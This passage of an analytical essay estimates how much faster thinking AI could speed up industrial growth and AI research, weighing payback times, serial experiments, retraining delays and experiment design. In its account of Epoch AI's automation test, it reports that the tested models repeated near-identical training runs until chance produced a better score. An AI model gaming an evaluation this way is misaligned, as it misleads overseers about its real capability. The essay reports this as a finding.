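| Costlier minerals and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
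| Delivery and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The top two rows support Hanson's claim about speed. If all mental and physical work cost nothing, the economy would grow only about 8% faster than it does when robots and computers cost money. Minds that thought infinitely fast at no cost could not increase growth by more than that unless they also changed how production works.

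A single robot would pay for itself in far less time than the economy takes to double. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night. It would then earn about $260,000 a year and cover its cost in six weeks. But making more robots takes steel, machine tools and electricity, and the plants that supply these take longer to reproduce themselves. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that each industry's payback time limits the growth of the whole economy, and that energy is the tightest limit with current technology.

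Binder's result agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, and he cites Forethought's 2025 work on an industrial explosion as one of them. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the result follows from that assumption. Binder also allows average delays of only one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders commit the materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and six months is reasonable for a factory that takes a year.

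Readers of the series questioned whether the economy could double its production of advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by expanding chip production more. A commenter answered that this depends on whether extra spending can speed up a very complex industry, which the Samsung engineer also doubted. Another thought it might be hard to build many more of ASML's machines, but not to build more factories for less advanced chips. Binder had not yet examined chips in detail, so his average growth rate doesn't show whether chip production could double every year.

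Companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but output had been doubling every six months, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Total robot output doubled about every three years. Epoch AI says the main shortage is of high-precision gearboxes for robots' joints, which limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit in the meantime. These growth rates come from people expanding a small industry with the help of a much larger one, which is easier than having robots reproduce the whole economy.

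### New designs and old tools

A faster-thinking AI could use its extra subjective time to redesign factories so that they reproduce more quickly, which would shorten construction delays.

Binder examines this possibility in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using only methods that exist now or have existed since 1947. Factories without people need no offices, and their vehicles need no driver's cabs. Older methods can also be better when labor is cheap. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers may need less equipment than a modern one with five, and robots could do the fifty jobs. Durable machines are much less attractive, as in Hanson's economy, because output that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Making equipment cheaper and less durable is one of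 the less certain changes. His limits on how far builders could take it are engineering guesses by Anthropic's Claude, not based on measurements.

A commenter on the series proposed using smaller machinery. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast when the machinery is a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The commenter calculated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks and could later build full-sized equipment. This is close to Hanson's range, but the calculation is rough and nobody has built such a workshop.

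Some steps can't be shortened by a redesign that keeps the same materials. Ordinary concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and precast parts need about two weeks to cure. A different material might avoid the wait, but someone would have to test it.

Engineers also need output to learn from. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, the economist Phil Trammell says there is a limit to how much any number of engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes. He attributes this to the difficulty of dividing a project among many minds, which a single fast thinker would not face. At s = 100, such a thinker could work for more than eight subjective hours in those five minutes, but the line would have made only five minutes' worth of parts for it to examine.

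The biggest obstacle for an agent in a hurry is the first new plant, which has to be built with the old tools. Suppose that takes a year, and each plant can then build its successor in half the time its own construction took. The intervals are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so any number of generations fits within two years. Better designs for the later plants would shorten the second year, but the first plant would still take 12 months. The AI could instead choose a worse design for the first plant that takes only six months to build, and might well do so if its deadline were close.

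The same problem delays a whole economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an automated sector that reinvests all its net output while the existing economy contributes a fixed share of its own output each year. In a simplified version, with a share of 10%, the automated sector matches the old economy's output after

log₂(1 + 1/0.1) ≈ 3.5

of its own doubling times. If it can double every year, this takes three and a half years, and if a redesign lets it double every six months, it still takes about 21 months. Binder's fuller model, which covers 71 industries, also gives several years for the first doubling of total output. Binder explains that autonomous robots are scarce at the start, and so are the machine tools for making more of them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, and then only two more to double again.

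An AI could help before the first new plant was ready by running existing plants better. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Binder attributes roughly a third of the variation between plants to management, research, information technology and workers' education, all of which AI might supply. Improving a plant's schedule or tracing its defects can bring gains within weeks, because the building and most of the machines are already there.

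## Steps in AI research that must follow one another

AI research has fewer physical delays than manufacturing or medicine. Once the computers are running, nobody has to process wafers or grow cells, because the experiments are programs. Most are training runs, in which a model learns by adjusting its weights. A training run still takes calendar time, from minutes for a toy model to months for a leading one, and researchers often need its result before they can choose the next run.

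How much this slows a fast thinker depends on the research's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many workers there are. Serial depth measures how much time, in Yudkowsky's sense, the research needs. Suppose a researcher wants to find the best value of a training setting to within a sixty-fourth of its range. Each test takes a day and shows whether the value was too high or too low. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes six tests and six days. Testing 63 evenly spaced values at once takes one day but ten times the computing power. Getting 64 times the precision takes either 12 days of single tests or one day of 4,095 simultaneous tests. More computers can therefore reduce serial depth, but the computing power needed rises steeply. Thinking a hundred times faster saves only the minutes spent choosing the next value.

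Some steps in AI research will still have to follow one another, however much a company spends. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. A company could in principle skip training by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best, but even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) versions. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the equipment needed to store them all.

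### Three companies with the same computing power

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much faster AI progress would be if AIs did the research. It compares three imaginary companies, each with as much computing power as 10 million Nvidia H100 chips provide in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
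| Time to think | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Researchers | None better than today's median | Like a leading company's | All as good as the best |
| H100-years for each year of a researcher's work | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AIs work 50 times faster than people, so it fits 50 years of work into one calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination.

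Greenblatt and Lifland first guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Because a larger staff duplicates more work, they cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raise AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. They treat each change as a factor of about three.

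The main objection is that all three companies can run the same number of large experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) write that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Suppose each company has enough computing power for ten of these. SlowCorp has to plan all ten within a week, while AutomatedCorp's researchers can think about each one for five subjective years and would surely choose better experiments. But if progress depends mainly on how many large experiments a company runs, the three companies' results would be more similar than Greenblatt and Lifland suppose.

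Greenblatt and Lifland accept that conclusion for anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp. It is harder to believe that slowing researchers down would do great harm while speeding them up would do little good. This could happen because companies already balance spending on staff and computers. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of its water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt this matters much in AI, because the computing power used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, and research kept advancing across that range.

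Davidson and Houlden point out that that growth has not increased the number of experiments at the scale of a leading model, because leading models have grown too. This weakens the reply, since the history doesn't show what would happen if a company did 2,500 times as much thinking, as AutomatedCorp does, with the same number of large experiments.

Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. The aliens would see human researchers much as people see AutomatedCorp, and could make the same arguments for doubting that so much extra speed would help. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that, without evidence that the returns to speed start to diminish at around human speed, speeding researchers up should matter about as much as slowing them down by the same factor.

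Waiting time is a reason to expect a difference. Suppose a project needs one human year of thinking and three months of training runs. It takes the aliens a little over 50 years, people 15 months, and an AI at s = 50 a little over three months. Going from alien to human speed makes the project 40 times faster, but going from human speed to the AI's makes it less than five times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland deliberately leave waiting time out of the thought experiment by asking readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from running one program for 50 years, and any trouble SlowCorp would have finishing one in a week. In practice, a fast company could recover some of the lost speedup by choosing projects with shorter training runs.

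### How far thinking can replace computing power

The estimate of 20 combines faster thinking with more researchers and better ones. Davidson and Houlden separate the effects of speed and numbers with a simple economic model. In it, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the amount of thinking when computing power is fixed. If every researcher thinks 30 times faster, progress is √30 (about 5.5) times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Both changes together make it 15 times faster.

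With 50 in place of 30, speed contributes a factor of 7.1 and numbers contribute 3.2, for a total of 23. That is close to Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, because the square root is an assumption and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for their allowance for duplicated work. Forethought interviewed five researchers about a similar scenario, and their estimates of the acceleration in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. When the interviewers asked about each source of acceleration separately, the answers implied a mean of 14. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 for progress in software alone, with a median of 8.

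The square root also has no ceiling. A speedup of 10,000 would make progress 100 times faster without a single extra experiment, whereas the payback model has a floor that no speedup can lower. The two disagree about how easily thinking can take the place of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, and it rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Suppose thinking and computing power start with equal weight, and thinking then speeds up by a factor s while computing power stays the same. The pace of research rises by a factor of

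(½ s^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1)).

| Elasticity σ | Pace at s = 50 | Pace as s grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 4.8 | 29 |
| 1 | 7.1 | No limit |
| 2 | 16 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting. Davidson and Houlden's square root corresponds to an elasticity of 1. A modest difference in elasticity hardly matters at low speedups, but it determines whether a very fast thinker soon reaches a limit.

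The evidence on σ is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far research labor and computing power can replace each other in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which covers the full range in the table. The result may depend on what counts as an experiment. A company with ten times as much computing power can run ten times as many small experiments, but if its leading model has also grown tenfold, it can run only as many experiments at that model's scale as before.

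Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought having ten times less computing power would slow them by 40%. That suggests researchers can fairly easily substitute their own work for computing power, at least over a factor of ten. But AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times less computing power per year of a researcher's work than NormalCorp, so the interviews provide little evidence about it.

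Another limit applies if AI can't do every research task, because people will have to do the rest at human speed. Tadepalli models research as a large number of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. Here σ measures how far more work on one task can make up for less on another. However much thinking the AI supplies, total research can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and none can make up for another (σ = 0), the limit is 10, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit is about 370. If AI can do only half the tasks, the two limits are 2 and 5.9.

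These limits might not last long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long skilled people take to do the software and research tasks that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which at σ = 0.61 would raise the limit about tenfold. In the simulations, AI progress accelerates without more computers or researchers in 49% of cases. But Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, not their experiments, so any limit from experiments would be additional.

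### Dividing work among many copies

For now, AI companies can run more copies of an AI more easily than they can make each copy faster, so much of their extra thinking will come from AIs working in parallel. Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell thinks this is implausible. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one idea, so extra researchers help only if someone can find different useful work for them.

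In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals either the raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. An example of this technology is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more computing power at once. If a company has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy, adding another million doesn't increase its useful research effort.

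The limit matters when AI improves itself. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, Trammell's model gives the same result as the usual models, including an explosion of progress if they predict one. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology being researched, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

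Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important limit. Copies of an AI may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time improvement when AIs take over research. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

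A single very fast thinker needs no such coordination, but it would have the same biases throughout and would still have to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. More computers allow more of these sequences to run at once, but Trammell writes that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. The problem could be to train NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work, and the experimenters could see whether better coordination tools raised that size. They would have to separate the effect of repeated work from the effect of the problem getting harder, as any problem does once the easy improvements are gone.

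### How long one automated trial takes

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with ten on a similar problem. The task, Parameter Golf, is to train a language model that fits in 16 megabytes, using eight H100 chips for at most ten minutes. An agent thinks of a change, edits the code and submits a trial, which a separate program scores. Nobody intervened during the search.

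Ning and colleagues divide the time for a trial into running the program, evaluating the result, waiting in the queue and logging. One agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 26.5 minutes. That time also included the agent's thinking and coding, which the breakdown doesn't list separately. If the program ran for its full ten minutes, everything else took 16.5 minutes. Even if the agent spent all of that remaining time thinking, infinitely fast thinking would have let it complete trials only about 2.7 times as often.

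Ten specialist agents completed 18.15 trials an hour, eight times as many as one agent. But each of the ten took 33 minutes per trial, compared with 26.5 for an agent working alone, because they had to share the chips, the queue and a common record of results.

The ten specialists also made more progress than the single agent in the same number of trials. After 200 trials, they had improved the model's score by 0.73%, compared with 0.52% for the single agent. Ten agents without specialties improved it by 0.60%. The single agent could base every trial on all the earlier results, while the ten had to start many trials before others had finished. The ten evidently gained more from trying a wider range of ideas than they lost by starting trials with fewer results to build on.

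When agents couldn't see the results of earlier trials, however, 200 trials improved the score by only 0.33%. So an agent needs to learn from earlier trials, but it doesn't have to wait for every one of them. The differences are small and come from a single run of each setup, so they are only a first indication of what Trammell's test might find.

The search also slowed because later trials brought smaller gains, a reason unrelated to the number of agents. The specialists went on to complete 900 trials, but the last 700 raised the improvement only from 0.73% to 0.81%. At 18 trials an hour, the first 200 took 11 hours and brought nine-tenths of the gain. The other 700 would have taken another 39 hours, so an agent with a deadline would have stopped early.

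Research can reduce the time that later experiments take, and the agents sometimes found ways to do this. In a second task, one of them discovered that the program was using a slow method for part of its calculations. Replacing it saved time in every later run, and other agents used that time to train the model on more data.

### Training runs that last months

Ning and colleagues note that agents can learn by repeated trials only if results come back quickly enough to affect later choices. A leading model took about three months to train in 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At s = 100, three months is 25 subjective years. A company that had to train every generation from scratch could complete at most four generations a year in sequence, even if its researchers thought infinitely fast.

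The company could continue its research during the training, but new ideas might have to wait for the next run. If 100-day runs follow one another without a gap, an idea that comes at a random moment waits an average of 50 days for the next run to start and another 100 for it to finish. It therefore takes an average of 150 days for the idea to improve a finished model, however long the researchers took to think of it.

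Training runs can become shorter than three months, however. If researchers find an algorithm that needs half as much computation to reach the same level of ability, the company can train a better model in three months or an equally good one in six weeks. Forethought's first analysis estimates how much this trade-off slows down an AI that is improving itself. If no retraining were needed, the AI's software would have to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, because the runs must also take half as long, so progress takes about 20% longer to accelerate. If one doubling were enough without retraining, retraining would raise the number to two.

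This assumes that the company can spread a run over enough chips to finish it in half the time. Forethought says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if the serial depth of training prevents that.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which AIs take over the research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. Software quality reaches infinity after about 16 months, compared with about five if no retraining is needed. Starting with 30-day runs cuts the slowdown from a factor of about three to about two. No real system would become infinitely good, but the comparison shows that progress would be considerably faster if companies shortened their training runs before automating research. Forethought concludes that such an explosion would probably take more than ten months unless companies shorten the runs first or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

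The analysis is a rough research note, and some of its figures disagree. In the text, a measure of total training grows a hundredfold in 200 days, but in the accompanying table it grows 13-fold. Davidson and Houlden later modeled training runs that get shorter as progress speeds up. Including retraining then changed the chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year by only about one percentage point, and the chance was almost 60% either way. But that version of the model assumes the runs can shrink whenever necessary, so it can't show whether they would.

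Some improvements, such as a better prompt, a new tool or a more efficient way of running an existing model, don't require retraining and can start to help almost at once. An AI with two months left would have to look for improvements like these, because a three-month training run would finish after its deadline.

### Evidence from 2026

AI progress sped up in 2026 by at least one measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Their prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after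 that, which is seven times as fast.

These are rates per calendar year, so they are direct evidence of faster progress, but they don't show whether faster thinking caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The sudden improvement could then be a backlog of human research reaching a finished model all at once, followed by larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

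In the same post, gw infers that five or six months separated Spud from OpenAI's next major pretrained model, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If OpenAI finished its research before training the model, the research took the remaining one to three months, and instant thinking would have brought the model forward by that much.

Prediction error also leaves out some progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make great progress in that stage without any change in its prediction-error curve. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article includes Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

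More direct evidence would come from inside the companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, even the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

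In July, METR (2026) also cited self-reports from staff that AI had raised their productivity about twofold in one study and fourfold in another, though both studies included caveats. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster. Even if that is right, a project in which engineering takes half the time would finish only 19% sooner.

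Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole piece of research by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a recent method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

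Fable 5 achieved no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of calendar time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's work, the figure fell to 15%, which is the relevant number for an agent with a deadline.

Both models also used some of their chip time to repeat nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Faster thinking would not have made those repeats useful. Two newer models that appeared to know the human method from their training data did better, but still didn't fully match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

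The test covers only one problem, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. It is evidence against assuming that the models tested could already staff AutomatedCorp with researchers as good as the best people. It is less informative about how long a more capable AI would take, because the budget was in chip-hours rather than calendar time. If an AI could plan every experiment in advance, it could use 3,000 chip-hours in one hour on 3,000 chips. On eight chips, this would take more than two weeks, but the AI could use each result to choose the next experiment.

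## How far extra thought can replace waiting

An AI that could predict the result of a training run would not have to wait for it. Latency, L, is fixed in the payback model, but an agent with subjective years to spare can use some of them to reduce it. It can study results others have already collected, choose its experiments more carefully, replace slow tests with quick ones, or start several experiments before it knows which it will need. It can also buy more or faster equipment.

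### Data that other people have gathered

AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shows how much waiting researchers can avoid by using old data. It predicts how proteins, which are chains of amino acids, fold into the shapes that largely determine what they do. Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids quickly, but measuring its shape can take months or years. When DeepMind began to publish its predictions, biologists knew the sequences of almost 220 million proteins but had measured the shapes of only about 55,000, or one in 4,000, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Even for human proteins, decades of effort had covered only 17% of the amino acids, as Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

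*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version of AlphaFold that closed most of this gap. A public database now holds about 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions. At their average rate since the 1970s, laboratories would have needed tens of thousands of years to measure that many protein shapes.

But AlphaFold learned to make these predictions from more than 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, according to the review *Structural biology*. As with Moderna's two-day vaccine design, other people had done the waiting beforehand. An AI in 1970 that thought a million times faster than a person would not have had those examples. It could have tried to calculate the shapes from the laws of physics, but AlphaFold's success isn't evidence that this would have worked, because AlphaFold relies on statistical patterns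 in the measured structures.

Biologists also still measure structures. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that the predictions speed up laboratory work but don't replace it. For example, the detector in X-ray crystallography records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape. Researchers can recover the rest without another experiment if they have a model that closely resembles the protein. AlphaFold often supplies one, even in some cases where every model based on earlier measurements had failed, according to *AlphaFold two years on*. Biologists still have to grow the crystal and put it in the X-ray beam.

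### Did nanotechnology follow?

AlphaFold partly tests a prediction Yudkowsky made in 2013. He wrote that if thought alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". His scenario begins much like the one Kelly was answering, with an AI that predicts protein shapes and emails its orders to laboratories. The AI then uses the proteins to build an improved version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. The new version serves as a molecular factory, and the AI soon has machinery that can build with atomic precision.

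The first step has happened without a superhuman AI. When Yudkowsky wrote, some of the best work on protein structure still came from Foldit, which collected guesses from many volunteers. He correctly took this as a sign that better algorithms could improve the results a lot.

More than five years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has built a molecular factory. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) gives an idea of what is possible now. The experimenters used a scanning tunneling microscope to move pairs of carbon atoms from molecules to chosen sites on a silicon surface, then joined further pairs to make short chains. This advance in placing atoms precisely came from microscopy rather than protein design, and it is still far from a molecular factory.

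Slow steps remain even for researchers who have AlphaFold to predict protein structures. Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that protein design would lead to molecular machinery. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that AI has opened this path after 40 years of disappointing progress, but that "the chain of required developments remains long". The chain runs through protein engineering and then several more generations of materials and devices.

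This is much weaker evidence about a superhuman AI. AlphaFold only predicts structures, so people had to do everything else at human speed, while the AI in the scenario would also design the later steps. Perhaps few people were trying, since Drexler complains that most nanotechnology funding went to new materials rather than molecular machines. He also expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI setting the pace, which would favor a fast thinker.

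The disagreement depends on how many experiments the later steps need. AlphaFold learned from 170,000 measured structures, but there are hardly any working examples of artificial molecular machines that build other things. A superhuman AI might need few examples, or might get them quickly from laboratories that run experiments to order. AlphaFold's success doesn't show that a superhuman AI could do either, because the data AlphaFold needed already existed.

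### Choosing better experiments

Old data cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Yudkowsky imagines a fast AI as a civilization shut in a box with slow internet access, extracting every possible inference from what it receives. But he also notes a computer science result that a learner who can choose its own questions may learn at a fundamentally different rate from one who sees only the answers to questions other people chose. In the search for a training setting, for example, six well-chosen tests were as effective as 63 evenly spaced ones.

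Researchers who build self-driving laboratories measure this advantage with an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a certain result divided by the number the laboratory's software needs. If choosing conditions at random takes 60 experiments and the software takes 10, the factor is six. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of six among published values, which ranged from 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher when an experiment had more variables to adjust.

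Most of these studies compared the software with random choices, which are easy to beat. To find the best temperature for making a material, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. In another comparison, on a reaction with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got 15% higher yields than the software over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' knowledge helped most at the start, when there were few results to learn from. An AI with both their knowledge and the software's method would presumably do better than either.

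An acceleration factor of six means that the software needs one-sixth as many experiments, but the research doesn't necessarily finish six times sooner. Suppose each experiment takes a day. On one instrument, the 60 random experiments take 60 days and the software's ten take ten days. With 60 instruments, the random experiments all finish in one day. The software still takes ten days if it uses each result to choose the next experiment, although it needs only one instrument.

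Acceleration factors from different laboratories are also hard to compare. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a factor means little unless it is clear what work each side of the ratio includes. A laboratory can raise its factor by running instruments in parallel, choosing an easier test, or leaving out setup time and human labor, even if it confirms fewer findings for the resources it uses. The review also separates operating time from calendar time, because laboratories may run in short bursts with long interruptions. The payback period includes all of those interruptions, so it has to be measured in calendar time.

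Even a researcher who chooses experiments well needs many of them when the result depends very sharply on the conditions. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, a narrower peak took proportionately more experiments to find, because a test that missed the peak revealed little about where it was. But the software's advantage over random choices was larger for narrower peaks. Noisy measurements made the narrowest peaks much harder to find.

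An AI must also learn from its results to gain anything by waiting for them, and language models have not always done so. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study that shuffled the results shown to AI agents designing experiments. The agents often chose the same experiments as before, so the real results had evidently made little difference to their choices. Newer models may do better.

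### Simulations and quicker tests

In the review by Adesiji and colleagues, the clearest case of computation replacing experiments is a search for the toughest design of a small structure. Software given simulation results at the start needed a tenth as many physical experiments as software given no information. Such a simulation is a good guide because engineers understand well how solid shapes bend and break.

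Other processes are much harder to simulate. One of the most accurate standard methods for calculating chemical reactions has a running time that grows with about the seventh power of the molecule's size. A molecule twice as large therefore takes about 128 times as long, and a computer a hundred times faster can handle a molecule less than twice as large in the same time. Chemists have quicker approximations, but they need measurements to find out where those go wrong. Speeding up an AI's thinking doesn't make a given simulation run faster, though the AI might find a better method.

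A quick physical test can sometimes predict the result of a slow one. To find out how long a battery lasts, an engineer can charge and discharge it until it wears out. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers instead predicted battery life from the first cycles. They screened 224 ways of fast charging in 16 days, then validated the results. In another battery project, a robot searched for liquids that conduct well, but the researchers still had to test the best ones in complete cells because a battery needs more than good conductivity.

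Hur and Lee propose an AI agent that decides when a quick test is enough. The agent predicts an expensive measurement from cheap ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. If the uncertainty is low, it accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it orders the expensive measurement. For metal parts, it could use a hardness test to predict how much pulling force a part can withstand before it breaks. This works within one family of alloys as long as hardness and strength change together. It fails when hidden pores weaken the metal, because pressing on the surface doesn't detect them.

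There is no evidence yet of how much time this would save. Hur and Lee were still building the laboratory in July 2026 and reported no results, though they plan to measure the clock time needed to reach a target. The example of the pores also shows a problem with relying on estimated uncertainty. An agent learns how far to trust a quick test from parts it has tested both ways, so it may be confidently wrong about a new kind of part that fails for a different reason.

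Suppose a design needs ten rounds of testing and a full test takes 30 days. If a one-day test can replace the full one in the first nine rounds, the project takes 39 days instead of 300. If the design then has only an even chance of passing the full test, and the AI has to repeat all ten rounds whenever it fails, the average rises to 78 days. That is still nearly four times faster than using the full test in every round, but the project can't take less than 30 days as long as it needs one full test at the end.

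Skipping that last test can be a mistake. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, tried to produce 57 target compounds in 17 days and checked its products with automated X-ray analysis. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 correction upheld 36 of the lab's 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. An agent might accept that error rate when choosing materials for further tests, but not when it is about to build a factory around one of them.

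### Starting the next experiment early

Suppose a project consists of ten experiments that each take a month and answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer determines which experiment should come next. In sequence, they take ten months. An agent with enough equipment could instead prepare for every possible answer. It would start the first experiment, both candidates for the second, all four candidates for the third, and so on up to 512 candidates for the tenth. This takes

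1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

experiments, of which it would use ten, but it would finish in one month.

Good judgment makes this far cheaper. Suppose the agent can predict each answer correctly with probability p. It starts only ten experiments, choosing each on the assumption that its predictions about the earlier ones are right. At the end of the month it keeps the results up to and including the first one it got wrong, and starts again from there. Each wrong prediction costs another month, except one about the tenth experiment, which nothing depends on. The average duration in months is therefore

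1 + 9(1 − p),

and the average number of experiments is 10 + 45(1 − p).

| Strategy | Average months | Average experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Follow predictions, p = 0.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| Follow predictions, p = 0.7 | 3.7 | 23.5 |
| Follow predictions, p = 0.9 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Follow predictions, p = 0.99 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Prepare for every answer | 1 | 1,023 |

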